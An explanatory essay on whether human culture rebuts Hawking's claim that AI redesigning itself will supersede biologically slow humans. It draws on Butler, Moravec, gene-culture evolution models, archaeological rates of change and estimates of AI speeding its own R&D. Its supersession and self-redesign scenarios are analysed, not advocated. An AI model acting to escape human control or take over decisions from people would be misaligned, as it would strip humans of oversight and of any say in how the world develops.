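# Does human culture answer the argument that slow biological evolution dooms humans against AI?

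## The argument from slow biology and the reply from culture

The slow-biology argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) will supersede humans because genetic evolution is far slower than the redesign of machines. Its best-known statement comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in a 2 December 2014 interview for the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Asked about the new system that helped him write and speak, which used a basic form of AI, Hawking said that a machine able to match people would go on to redesign itself, faster and faster. People, whom he described as "limited by slow biological evolution", would be unable to keep up, and machines would supersede them.

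The usual objection is that humans long ago stopped adapting mainly through their genes. People learn from each other, make tools and build institutions, and they can change all of these within a lifetime. Both this objection, the culture reply, and the argument it answers are about a century and a half older than Hawking's interview.

Hawking quantified the contrast in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, from the same week. He said genetic engineering would let people improve their own DNA but would take about 18 years to show a benefit, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He had been making the comparison for years. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, obtained the wording from him after the press misreported an interview he had given to a German magazine. He repeated the comparison to the Daily Telegraph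 a month later, in Highfield (2001), *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*. His remedy then was to connect computers directly to the brain.

A child takes roughly 18 years to grow up. In that time, a computer on Hawking's schedule doubles in power twelve times, becoming about 4,000 times as powerful. The comparison is imperfect because it sets a waiting time beside a doubling time, and processor speed is not intelligence. It also favors biology, since deliberate changes to DNA would work much faster than natural selection. But the main problem is that neither number measures how fast people learn, which they can do in schools, laboratories and parliaments without any change to their genes.

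### The steps of the argument

The argument is conditional. Hawking's fuller wording, in RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014), begins "Once humans develop artificial intelligence". Given that, it runs:

1. To compete with AI, humans must adapt at a rate comparable to AI's.
2. Genes set the rate at which humans adapt.
3. AI can redesign itself much faster than genes change.
4. So humans cannot compete, and AI supersedes them.

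Supersession means that AI replaces humans as the agents that decide how the world develops, whether or not humans survive. Surviving humans would be in a position like that of a family dog, which may be well fed and much loved but has no say in where the family lives.

Defenders of the culture reply can grant that AI redesigns itself quickly and that whoever adapts too slowly loses. They need to dispute only the claim that genes determine how fast humans adapt. Hawking compares the rate at which AI improves with the rate at which human genes change. If people adapt mainly through culture, the relevant comparison is between AI and human culture, and the fact that AI improves faster than genes change does not settle the outcome. Influenza viruses, for example, evolve far faster than people do, and people respond every year with an updated vaccine.

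The reply only removes a premise, though. Anyone who expects *a* to outpace *c* as well can restate the slow-biology argument with "culture" in place of "genes".

Bishop answers Hawking without appealing to culture. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he argues that no program can have consciousness or genuine understanding, so some part of the human mind will always lie beyond AI, and a person working with an AI will always be stronger than the AI alone. He rejects the assumption that AI can catch up with people, so his argument does not depend on how fast culture changes.

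### Knowledge that no one could invent alone

The reply from culture rests on cumulative culture, which is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Spectacles, for example, depend on glassmaking, lens grinding, the optics of the eye and the optician's test, and no wearer could work all of that out from scratch.

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) applies the idea directly to fears of runaway AI. He argues that humans owe their success far more to cumulative culture than to brainpower, and he cites capable people who had to do without it. In 1846, two British ships under Sir John Franklin stuck fast in the ice at King William Island, a place the Netsilik Inuit regard as rich in resources. The crews were well equipped and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic voyage, but every man died. Some fifty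 years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. In the Australian interior in 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition ground nardoo seeds as the local people did, but without roasting them first. The food satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B.

These cases are good evidence that raw intelligence is not enough. They are weaker evidence about AI, because an AI might have a record of Inuit techniques, which Franklin's men lacked. Levy concedes that an AI could learn the techniques from digitised journals, books and newspapers, and he sees no obstacle in principle to AIs building a cumulative culture of their own. His remaining optimism rests on the hope that AIs would have reason to value the diversity of human opinion, and he does not call the case decisive.

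The reply from culture allows that genes still matter. According to dual-inheritance theory, humans inherit both genes and culture, and the two evolve together. For example, children learn herding from their elders, but herding favours people whose genes let them digest milk as adults. ScienceAlert notes the unusually high lactose tolerance of South Asia's traditional buffalo herders. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue in a 2025 BioScience paper, described in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, that culture now has more influence than genes on human evolution because it solves problems much faster. Their everyday examples, given in IFLScience's *Humans are in the middle of a great evolutionary transition*, are corrective glasses, which more than three quarters of people wear, and caesarean section, which accounts for about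 one in three births in the United States. A surgeon can perform a caesarean in an hour, while natural selection could make difficult births less common only through many deaths.

### Butler's two answers

Samuel Butler, later known for the satirical novel *Erewhon*, wrote both sides of the dispute for the same newspaper. He was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 the Press of Christchurch printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", which appears in *Canterbury Pieces* in Butler (1914).

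In his letter, Butler argued that machines had advanced in "gigantic strides", from the simple lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, while animals and plants progressed slowly. He thought usefulness to man did for machines what natural selection does for living things, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them. People were also daily giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He expected man to become to machines what the horse and the dog are to man, and probably to be better off than in his wild state.

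The only obstacle was that machines could not reproduce. As long as people had to build, fuel and repair them, people and machines depended on each other. Butler did not expect this to last, because people had good reason to want machines that make machines and already owned some. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people were already in servitude to them.

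Two years later he took the other side in *Lucubratio Ebria*, published in The Press on 29 July 1865. He wrote that it was a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper" in treating machines as creatures that would triumph over mankind, but did not disclose that he was that correspondent. He now argued that machines are limbs people add to their bodies, and that the human organism now develops chiefly by adding them. In this view, an umbrella is an organ, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. He gave institutions a similar role, arguing that people are the offspring of the institutions and mechanical sciences they are born into as well as of their parents.

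Butler wrote that bees have a high civilisation, but that it hardly advances because their bodies change slowly and they have never learned to add other limbs, as humans do with tools. Without tools, humans would also be limited to the pace of their genes and would advance no faster than other animals.

This is nearly the complete reply from culture, but Butler did not explain in 1865 why machines would remain limbs, which do what their owners want. In 1863 he had written about machines with a self-acting power of their own. He also noted, half in jest, that the limbs are unequally shared, so that the main varieties of mankind were now the rich and the poor. Humanity as a whole might keep pace with its machines while most people did not.

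### Moravec and Hawking accept the premise

The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed that culture changes faster than genes but still concluded that machines would replace people. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described humans as relying on a fast-growing body of information stored outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. He wrote that this culture still depended "utterly on biological human beings", but that machines did more each year to maintain it. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they could continue cultural evolution "without us, and without the genes that built us". This would end the dependence on humans that had reassured Butler. Moravec looked forward to this future and did not think it meant oblivion for humanity.

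His argument is harder to answer than Hawking's sentence because it relies on the same premise as the culture reply. If human strength lies in knowledge and tools outside the body, other carriers could take them over. Moravec (1998), in *Escape Velocity*, adds a smaller worry, that modern ways of life evolved "much too fast for our biology to have kept up" and that many people adapt to them with discomfort.

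Hawking had also accepted the premise, eighteen years before the BBC interview. In his public lecture *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) estimated that human genes hold about a hundred million bits of useful information and that a major national library holds about ten trillion bits, a hundred thousand times as much. He roughly estimated that human DNA had changed by about one bit a year since the split from the apes, while new books in English added a hundred billion bits a year, most of it garbage. He called the last ten thousand years an "external transmission phase" and insisted that it counted as evolution.

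He still thought biology would be decisive, partly because the brains that must use all this knowledge have evolved only at the Darwinian pace. Someone reading a book a day would need some 15,000 years to get through a national library, so people specialise more and more narrowly. They also keep the aggressive instincts of cave dwellers, in a world with nuclear weapons. His other reason was that he expected external transmission to be a short interlude before a phase of self-design, whether by machines or by genetically altered humans. When he said in 1996 that ordinary people "won't be able to compete", he meant with those altered humans, not with machines.

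The lecture gives the 2014 sentence a stronger reading, which pointing to libraries does not answer. However fast knowledge accumulates, a slowly evolving brain still has to take it in and act on it.

### The reply restated

A year before Hawking's interview, Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Sheffield, objected to comparing AI with one average person. Prescott (2013) argues in *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence* that the right comparison is with the whole human population and its tools, where no one person has to read the entire library. AI is itself one of those tools, so an advance in AI is also an advance for the culture that made it. In the notation above, *c* rises whenever *a* does.

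Prescott (2015), in *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*, used this argument directly against Hawking, saying that a malevolent AI would have to outwit people together with whatever loyal AI they could command. He gave the example of chess, saying the best players were teams of humans and computers, but this is out of date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are on Prescott's side of the question, wrote in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a human in a chess team can now hardly do better than defer to the machine. In any such partnership, better AI strengthens the team, but it strengthens the human partner only while that person still contributes something or at least chooses the aim.

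Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay presents AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity, restate the culture reply under the heading "Human ability is not constrained by biology". They propose discussing power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. Modern humans differ little from their ancestors in body or brain, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. Measured by power, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who act with its help, and they base predictions about forecasting and persuasion on this view.

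Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree over how quick and how abrupt it would be. Games provide a small-scale example of a fast one. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on a road are dangerous, so developers could not simply run the loop faster.

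The culture reply usually assumes that institutions change quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect organisations to take decades to absorb AI, and they count on that slowness to hold back its effects. This works only if AI has to go through human institutions to change anything. Where AI can act without waiting for them, their slowness delays people but not AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit, so their case depends on keeping AI systems from acquiring power of their own. The claim that human power came from technology is well supported, but it is about the past and does not establish who will hold power when technology can act for itself. Butler left that question open in 1865.

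Whether culture answers the argument therefore depends on three questions. Does culture free humans from the pace of genetic evolution, or does knowledge accumulate while brains and instincts barely change? Is culture fast enough to keep up with AI, given that people must adopt new practices as well as invent them? And will humans still control culture once machines can do the inventing and teaching?

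## Models of inheritance through genes and culture

For more than forty years, researchers have used mathematical models to determine when learning from others helps a species adapt. The models separate individual learning, in which someone works out a behaviour by trial and error, from social learning, in which they acquire it from someone else. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that social learning does not make a population better adapted just by being easier, as when copying a neighbour's fish trap takes less effort than inventing one.

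### Why copying alone does not help

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose environment has two possible states, such as wet and dry, each with one right behaviour. A snerdwump starts with a fitness of 1, gains 1 for the right behaviour and loses 1 for the wrong one, so guessing doesn't change its fitness on average. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but the time and danger of searching lower their fitness by 0.9, leaving it at 1.1. Copiers avoid this loss by doing what a random member of the previous generation did. Each generation has an 80% chance of a disturbance, after which the two states are equally likely.

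The first copier does well. It copies an individual learner, whose behaviour was right one generation ago. There is a 20% chance that nothing has happened since, in which case the behaviour is still right. Otherwise it is a coin toss. The copier's fitness is therefore 1.2, which beats 1.1, and copiers become more common. As they spread, more of them copy other copiers and the information gets older. If *p* is the share of copiers and *u* the chance of a disturbance, a copier's fitness is

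1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

When five snerdwumps in nine are copiers, the copiers' fitness has fallen to 1.1 and copying stops spreading. The population's average fitness is then also 1.1, the same as before anyone copied.

Average fitness also ends up at 1.1 in a calmer environment. With a 20% chance of disturbance, the first copier has a fitness of 1.8, but copiers then multiply until they make up 97% of the population. Behaviour also fits the environment less well. All snerdwumps behaved correctly when each learned for itself, but with copiers present, 75% do so in the first case and only 56% in the second. Nobody is worse off, because copiers avoid the loss of fitness that comes from learning, but fewer snerdwumps know the current state of their environment.

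Rogers still thought that culture had plainly helped people settle far outside the habitats of their primate ancestors, and that nobody had explained why. The snerdwumps in his model do not choose whom to copy, improve what they copy, or decide whether to copy based on how good their own information is. Anyone who wants to use culture to answer the slow-biology argument has to rely on one of these missing features, because the fact that people learn from each other is not enough.

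### Copying selectively and improving on the copy

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two of the founders of dual-inheritance theory, published an answer in 1995 and later restated it with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) compares Rogers's copiers to free riders, because they take information without producing any. Copying raises average fitness only if it also makes the population better at producing useful information.

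Culture can raise average fitness if people copy selectively. Some hunters may happen to see how the colour of ice relates to its strength just after a thaw. They can rely on what they saw, and the others can copy them. In Rogers's terms, suppose that half of all snerdwumps come across a clear clue, so that learning lowers their fitness by only 0.2, while it lowers the fitness of the rest by 0.9. If they all learn alone, average fitness is 1.45. If those without a clue copy instead, and the chance of disturbance is 20%, the average rises to 1.73. Copiers do not take over, because a snerdwump with a clue still does better by using it. With an 80% chance of disturbance, the average rises only to 1.46, so culture brings almost no benefit.

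People can also improve what they copy. Adjusting a reasonably good bow is much easier than designing one from nothing, and when someone learns alone, their improvements are lost when they die. Boyd and colleagues give the example of West Greenland kayaks. When firearms arrived, hunters could not use them afloat, because a kayak veered off course while the hunter took aim. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a prominent hunter, fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a European ship's rudder. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied him, made crude versions, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates kept the kayak straight, and small improvements over the next fifty years produced the modern keel.

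The younger hunters probably copied Reimer because he was successful, and Boyd and colleagues show that copying successful people can improve tools even if nobody understands how the tools work. Someone who copies every feature of the best archer's bow will copy the one that makes it shoot better. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) adds that understanding often comes later, as when engineers learned thermodynamics from steam engines that already worked.

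But people who accept what they cannot check will also accept mistakes. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy every step an adult performs, even the pointless ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. Boyd and colleagues regard this as a built-in drawback of culture. The trust that allows complex knowledge to build up also lets harmful ideas spread, as long as they are not obviously wrong.

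### How fast the environment can change

Social learning is worthwhile when the environment changes at an intermediate speed, or is "variable, but not too variable", as Boyd and Richerson (1996) put it in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*. If change is slow enough, natural selection can build the right behaviour into the genes, and learning is wasted effort. Copied knowledge is out of date by the time anyone uses it if change is too fast.

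One of their models shows how sharply the benefit falls. A learner looks at one member of the previous generation, copies that person's skill if they have one, and otherwise tries to work it out alone. Each change in the environment makes the old skill useless. Take a skill that only one person in twenty can work out alone, in a population where everyone copies if they can:

| Average time between changes | Chance of copying a skill that still works |
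|---|---|
| 100 generations | 83% |
| 10 generations | 31% |
| 2 generations | 5% |

At the fastest rate, copying succeeds no more often than working the skill out alone.

Their other model covers cumulative culture, in which each generation closes part of the gap between what people do and what would be best. If each generation copies the last and closes a tenth of the remaining gap, people have closed about 65% of the original gap after ten generations. Without copying, every generation starts again and never gets beyond the first tenth. If the best behaviour changes every five generations, people who copy close only about 41% of the gap before they have to start towards a new target.

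How quickly the environment can change before social learning stops evolving depends on the problem. Turner, Moya and colleagues (2023), in *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, simulated learners who copied from the previous generation and then kept experimenting for themselves. Social learning almost never evolved above a certain rate of change, which they call the "social learning ceiling". This ceiling was low when learners had only two options and a long life in which to try them. With many options, social learning could evolve even when the environment was more likely than not to change in each generation. Copying outdated behavior did less harm in that case because learners could recover by experimenting, and copying helped more in stable periods because nobody could try every option.

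People can also change whom they copy. In the simulations in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, learners in fast-changing environments gave less weight to a person's age and past success, and more to the current reward from that person's choice.

The human capacity for culture may be an adaptation to change within a certain range of speeds. In *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture*, Richerson and Boyd discuss the idea that the climate swings of the ice ages produced human cognition, though they consider it poorly specified. If this is right, people evolved to cope with an unstable climate, which does not guarantee that they can cope with much faster change.

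### What this implies when AI drives the change

A generation in these models can be much shorter than a human lifetime. Boyd and Richerson note that the same equations can describe quicker cultural change if each round of copying counts as a generation. Whether people can keep up with AI then depends on how many rounds of learning and teaching they complete before AI changes the problem again. Suppose a bank needs a year to develop a way of spotting forged voices and teach it to its staff. The training is worthwhile if the forgeries change every ten years, but if they change every six months, it is out of date before the staff complete it.

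This gives the slow-biology argument a better premise. Culture changes faster than genes, but its speed is also limited, and AI might exceed that limit. Two features of the models make the danger look greater than it is. Each change in the environment makes the old skill completely useless, whereas a bank that faces a new kind of forgery still knows how to keep accounts. Nobody controls these changes, just as nobody controls the weather, whereas people build AI and could in principle release it more slowly. The models also make the danger look smaller in one respect, because their environment does not respond to what people learn, whereas someone using AI to forge voices will study the bank's new defence.

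People can also learn from AI. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to a version of Rogers's model with 1,000 simulated people. Those who learned alone found the right behaviour about 63% of the time and incurred a penalty for doing so. Consulting the AI carried no penalty. At every step, the AI took on the average knowledge of the whole population, roughly as a language model learns from what people have written. The population ended up no better adapted than if everyone had learned alone, because the option of consulting the AI led fewer people to learn for themselves, which left the AI with less to learn from them.

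When the AI was blocked whenever it was likely to do worse than a person learning alone, people used it less but the average did not change. The average did rise when people consulted the AI first and, if its answer was wrong, learned for themselves. This helped less when the environment changed very fast. It also assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer, and Collins and colleagues cite evidence that they often cannot.

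An AI that could find things out for itself accurately, using few resources, raised the average substantially even if nobody checked its answers. An AI that was often wrong lowered the average unless people checked. Collins and colleagues then made each use of the AI reduce a person's own ability to learn by a tenth, so that ten uses left them with about a third of it. The population now did worse than one whose members checked answers without losing any ability. When people could also learn from each other, which took more resources but didn't reduce their ability to learn, they gradually went back to human teachers and recovered, provided there were still people worth learning from.

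### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Populations can also lose cultural knowledge. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, started from the archaeology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over about 8,000 years, Tasmanians lost several useful technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs.

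In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of them becomes the next generation's model. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and it is larger for harder skills. β measures how much the copies vary, *N* is the number of people learning from each other, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant 0.577 comes from the statistics of the best result in many tries. Skill grows if the expression is positive and decays if it is negative.

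The skill holds steady when *N* = *e*^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly easy skill, with α/β equal to 5, that takes about 83 people. For a harder skill, with α/β equal to 10, it takes about 12,400. A few bands of hunters could therefore keep the easy skill indefinitely but lose the hard one, even though each of them copied the best person available.

Because of the logarithm, going from 100 people to 200 adds as much to each generation's progress as going from one million to two million. Better teaching can have a much larger effect than doubling the population. If writing or schooling halves α for the harder skill, 83 people can maintain that skill instead of the 12,400 needed before.

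Archaeologists dispute whether population explains the Tasmanian record, and psychologists have tested the idea on groups in the laboratory. Boyd and colleagues describe a better documented loss among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but could not make them. They went without for about forty years, and their numbers fell, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and reintroduced the skills.

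*N* is the number of people who practise a skill, so it can shrink while the population grows. If most radiographers stopped reading scans because an AI read them better, the skill of those who continued could decline for the same reason. The world would still have the skill, but would depend on the AI for it.

### What biology still fixes

Brains use a lot of energy, and large heads make birth dangerous, so a bigger brain has to bring benefits that outweigh these drawbacks. According to the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, brains grew because they let animals store and manage more useful knowledge, which the animals either worked out alone or learned from others. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues tested this logic with equations and a simulation in which brain size, learning, group size and the length of childhood evolve together.

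Under some conditions the process feeds on itself. Knowledge accumulates, which favours brains that are better at learning from others, and those brains accumulate more knowledge. The knowledge also supports larger groups, with more people to learn from. Muthukrishna and colleagues find that the conditions are narrow:

- Copying must be accurate compared with what an individual can work out alone.
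- Learners need access to several people who know different amounts, and must be able to pick out those who know more.
- Knowledge must greatly improve survival, as it does in a rich environment.
- Someone must first have worked out something worth copying.

Boyd and Richerson had already shown that the last condition is hard to meet because the ability to copy well is nearly worthless to the first animal that has it, though very valuable once everyone does. For the skill that one person in twenty can work out, with a change every 100 generations, copying is worth about 17 times as much in a population of copiers as to a lone copier. Boyd and Richerson suggest that good copying evolved as a by-product of something else, such as the ability to guess what others want and believe.

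Forecasters have used this feedback loop to argue about AI takeoff. In humans, the genetic half of the loop took a few million years to triple the size of the brain. It has nearly stopped because mothers already have difficulty giving birth to babies with such large heads. Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that knowledge has kept growing because people divide it among specialists, teach it in compulsory schools and delay having children while they study.

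This partly answers Hawking's worry in 1996 that a slowly evolving brain cannot take in a fast-growing library. Culture allows people to adapt without waiting for their genes to change, but genes still largely determine how much one person, even a specialist, can learn, how quickly, and for how many years. Hawking allowed 18 years for a genetically improved child to grow up, which is also roughly how long it takes to educate an ordinary one.

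Waring and Wood argue that culture is taking over from genes as the main way humans inherit adaptations. In the University of Maine's *UMaine researchers* (2021), they stress both the speed of culture and the number of people it can come from, since a child has only two genetic parents but can learn from any number of peers and experts.

This claim is convincing about culture and genes, and it agrees with the models, but it is less reassuring about AI. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) also argue that culture weakens people's capacity to adapt genetically. Glasses, for example, remove most of the disadvantage of poor eyesight, so selection no longer acts against it and people need opticians more. The more culture has replaced genetic adaptation, the less people can rely on their genes if they lose control of culture.

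Waring and Wood also think that the unit that adapts is shifting from the individual to the culturally organised group. A company or a state might then adapt well to AI by letting it make the group's decisions, even though the group's human members would be superseded.

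## Measured rates of biological, cultural and AI change

Rogers and his successors chose the speeds of change in their models for convenience, so the models cannot show how fast real cultures adapt. Culture does not always change faster than biology. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the bodies of Darwin's finches on the Galapagos Islands change from one year to the next. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) was the first study to measure systematically whether culture is generally faster, by comparing human tools with animal bodies.

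### Arrowheads and animals on one scale

Biologists measure the speed of evolution in darwins. A trait that changes at one darwin grows or shrinks by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, in a million years. If a trait goes from *x*₁ to *x*₂ in Δ*t* million years, its rate in darwins is the size of

(ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*.

Suppose the spear points in a valley lengthen from 60 to 66 millimetres in 50 years. The natural logarithm of their length rises by ln 1.1, or 0.095, and 50 years is 0.00005 million years, so the rate is about 1,900 darwins. A longhouse that became 10% longer in the same time would have the same rate, because the change in the logarithm depends only on the proportional change in length.

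Perreault collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature, for traits such as the length of projectile points, the thickness of pots, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the depth of pit houses. He took another 503 rates from data on living and fossil animals. The artefact rates averaged 4,709 darwins and the animal rates 3,187, but these averages mix measurements over very different lengths of time, which distorts the comparison.

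Measured rates fall as the interval grows. If the spear points shrink back to 61 millimetres over the next 50 years, that change is also fast, at about 1,600 darwins. An archaeologist who finds only the first and last points sees a difference of one millimetre in a century and calculates 165 darwins. Traits also tend to stop changing once they reach a size that works, which lowers the rate measured over a long interval. Archaeologists usually measure recent objects over shorter intervals than ancient ones, which is partly why recent culture appears to change faster.

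Perreault corrected for this by fitting one line to the cultural rates and another to the biological rates, each showing how the rate falls with the interval. He could then compare the two over the same length of time:

| Interval | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| About six weeks | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1.5% (14,700 darwins) | 2.2% (22,000 darwins) |
| 1,000 years | 6% (61 darwins) | 42% (349 darwins) |

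Artefacts change about one and a half times as fast as animals when measured over a year, and nearly six times as fast when measured over a thousand years. Perreault suggests that the gap may widen partly because animals' bodies can respond to their surroundings without genetic change. Such responses would raise the measured rate of biological change over short intervals but would not accumulate.

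Many of the animals that evolve quickly live for only months. When Perreault measured change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years and leaving out the fossils, artefacts changed faster than animals over every interval. Culture therefore lets a long-lived species change at a speed otherwise limited to short-lived ones. This is direct evidence against the claim that genes set the rate at which humans adapt.

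### Songs, novels and moths

The evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues reached a less flattering result for modern culture in a 2020 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they analysed:

- 17,094 songs that entered the American Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010
- 2,210 car models from the American market of 1950 to 2010
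- 2,203 novels from America, Ireland and England, dating from 1840 to 1890
- 170,577 clinical articles that the British Medical Journal published between 1960 and 2008

Researchers tracked scores of cultural traits, such as loud guitars in songs, the wheelbase of cars and the amount of attention novels gave to the English aristocracy. They compared these with traits of moths, snails and Darwin's finches, which biologists had followed for decades in the hope of seeing evolution happen. The cultural traits changed about as fast as the animals did.

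Leroi thinks this happens because people like what is fairly familiar. Guitar rock sounds fresh when listeners have not heard much of it lately, so it returns to the charts, musicians imitate it, and listeners tire of it again. Each swing is quick, but over fifty years the swings mostly cancel out, like the lengthening and shrinking of the spear points.

In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected that the animals in the study have a new generation about every year. He thought the useful comparison was with a species that reproduces as slowly as humans. Leroi agreed that even the slowest-changing objects in his data evolve faster than human biology, but he defended his comparison by arguing that a pop song also has a generation of about a year, roughly the time musicians take to write, record and release songs inspired by it.

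Perreault's comparison is the right test of Hawking's premise, which concerns human genes. Leroi's is more useful for thinking about AI, because the pace of AI does not depend on the twenty years humans take to produce a new generation. In calendar time, some of modern culture changes no faster than moths evolve.

### What neither study measured

Most of these traits are poor measures of how well something works. For example, an arrowhead can become longer without becoming more effective for hunting deer. According to Inside Science, the general topics in medical journals have often stayed the same for fifty years, although treatments have developed rapidly. Car engine power, which Leroi's team tracked, is the closest either study comes to measuring performance.

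Perreault's method also tends to miss the fastest changes. He could calculate a rate only between objects that archaeologists recognise as versions of the same thing, so a switch from bows to rifles does not appear in the data as a very fast change in arrows. Archaeologists also often cannot tell rapid cultural change from the arrival of a new population, so Perreault kept to places where the population seemed continuous. He thinks that fast changes may be underrepresented as a result.

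He leaves open whether his results apply to institutions, social norms or information technology. Leroi could not get suitable data on computers or mobile phones, but expects that they evolve very fast. The two studies show that culture evolves faster than human genes, but not how quickly people can solve a new problem when they need to.

### AI in darwins

Computing, the part of culture that produced AI, grows much faster than anything in these studies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computing available for AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down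 to a tenfold increase a year. All three factors are uncertain. Another estimate they cite puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold, which would raise the total to more than twentyfold.

A tenfold increase in one year is a rate of 2.3 million darwins, because it raises the natural logarithm by 2.3 in a millionth of a million years. This is about a hundred times the typical rate for artefacts over one year and nearly four times the fastest rate in Perreault's data, about 615,000 darwins, which comes from iron and steel projectile points in Saskatchewan. The computers in Hawking's comparison, which doubled in power every 18 months, improved at about 460,000 darwins.

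The conversion illustrates the scale of the difference, but it cannot show that AI adapts a hundred times as fast as people. Arrowheads have a useful size, so a low rate of change may only mean that their makers had already found it. A four-centimetre arrowhead that grew tenfold a year would be four metres long after two years, which is too large to shoot. Developers, however, can nearly always use more effective compute.

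Compute is also an input to AI, and it is unclear how much ability it produces. Genewein and colleagues think ability could grow in proportion to effective compute, or each equal step in ability could require several times as much compute as the last. If each step requires ten times as much, tenfold annual growth in compute brings only one step a year. The human equivalent of compute would be something like the number of trained researchers or the size of their laboratories, which neither Perreault nor Leroi measured.

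Much of this growth is also a human achievement, since people decide how much to spend on chips and have designed most of the chips and algorithms. This supports Prescott's point that an advance in AI is also an advance for the culture that made it. People can also benefit from falling prices. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

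Hawking, though, was worried about machines that redesign themselves. For that, the important question is how much of the progress now comes from AI.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Much of the evidence comes from inside the companies that build AI. The most detailed outside examination is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and reviewed internal data on test results, computing and staffing.

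METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. At twice the old pace, AI would make two years' worth of progress in the year an organisation spends training its staff to deal with it.

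The public part of the estimate uses an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The scores cannot be converted to darwins because the index, like the Celsius scale, has an arbitrary zero, which makes it meaningless to say that a score has doubled. The estimate also compares AI only with its own past, so it does not show how fast AI is improving compared with people.

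METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability in data from 2023 onward. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single good idea from human researchers could produce a speed-up like that, so faster progress alone does not show that AI is improving itself.

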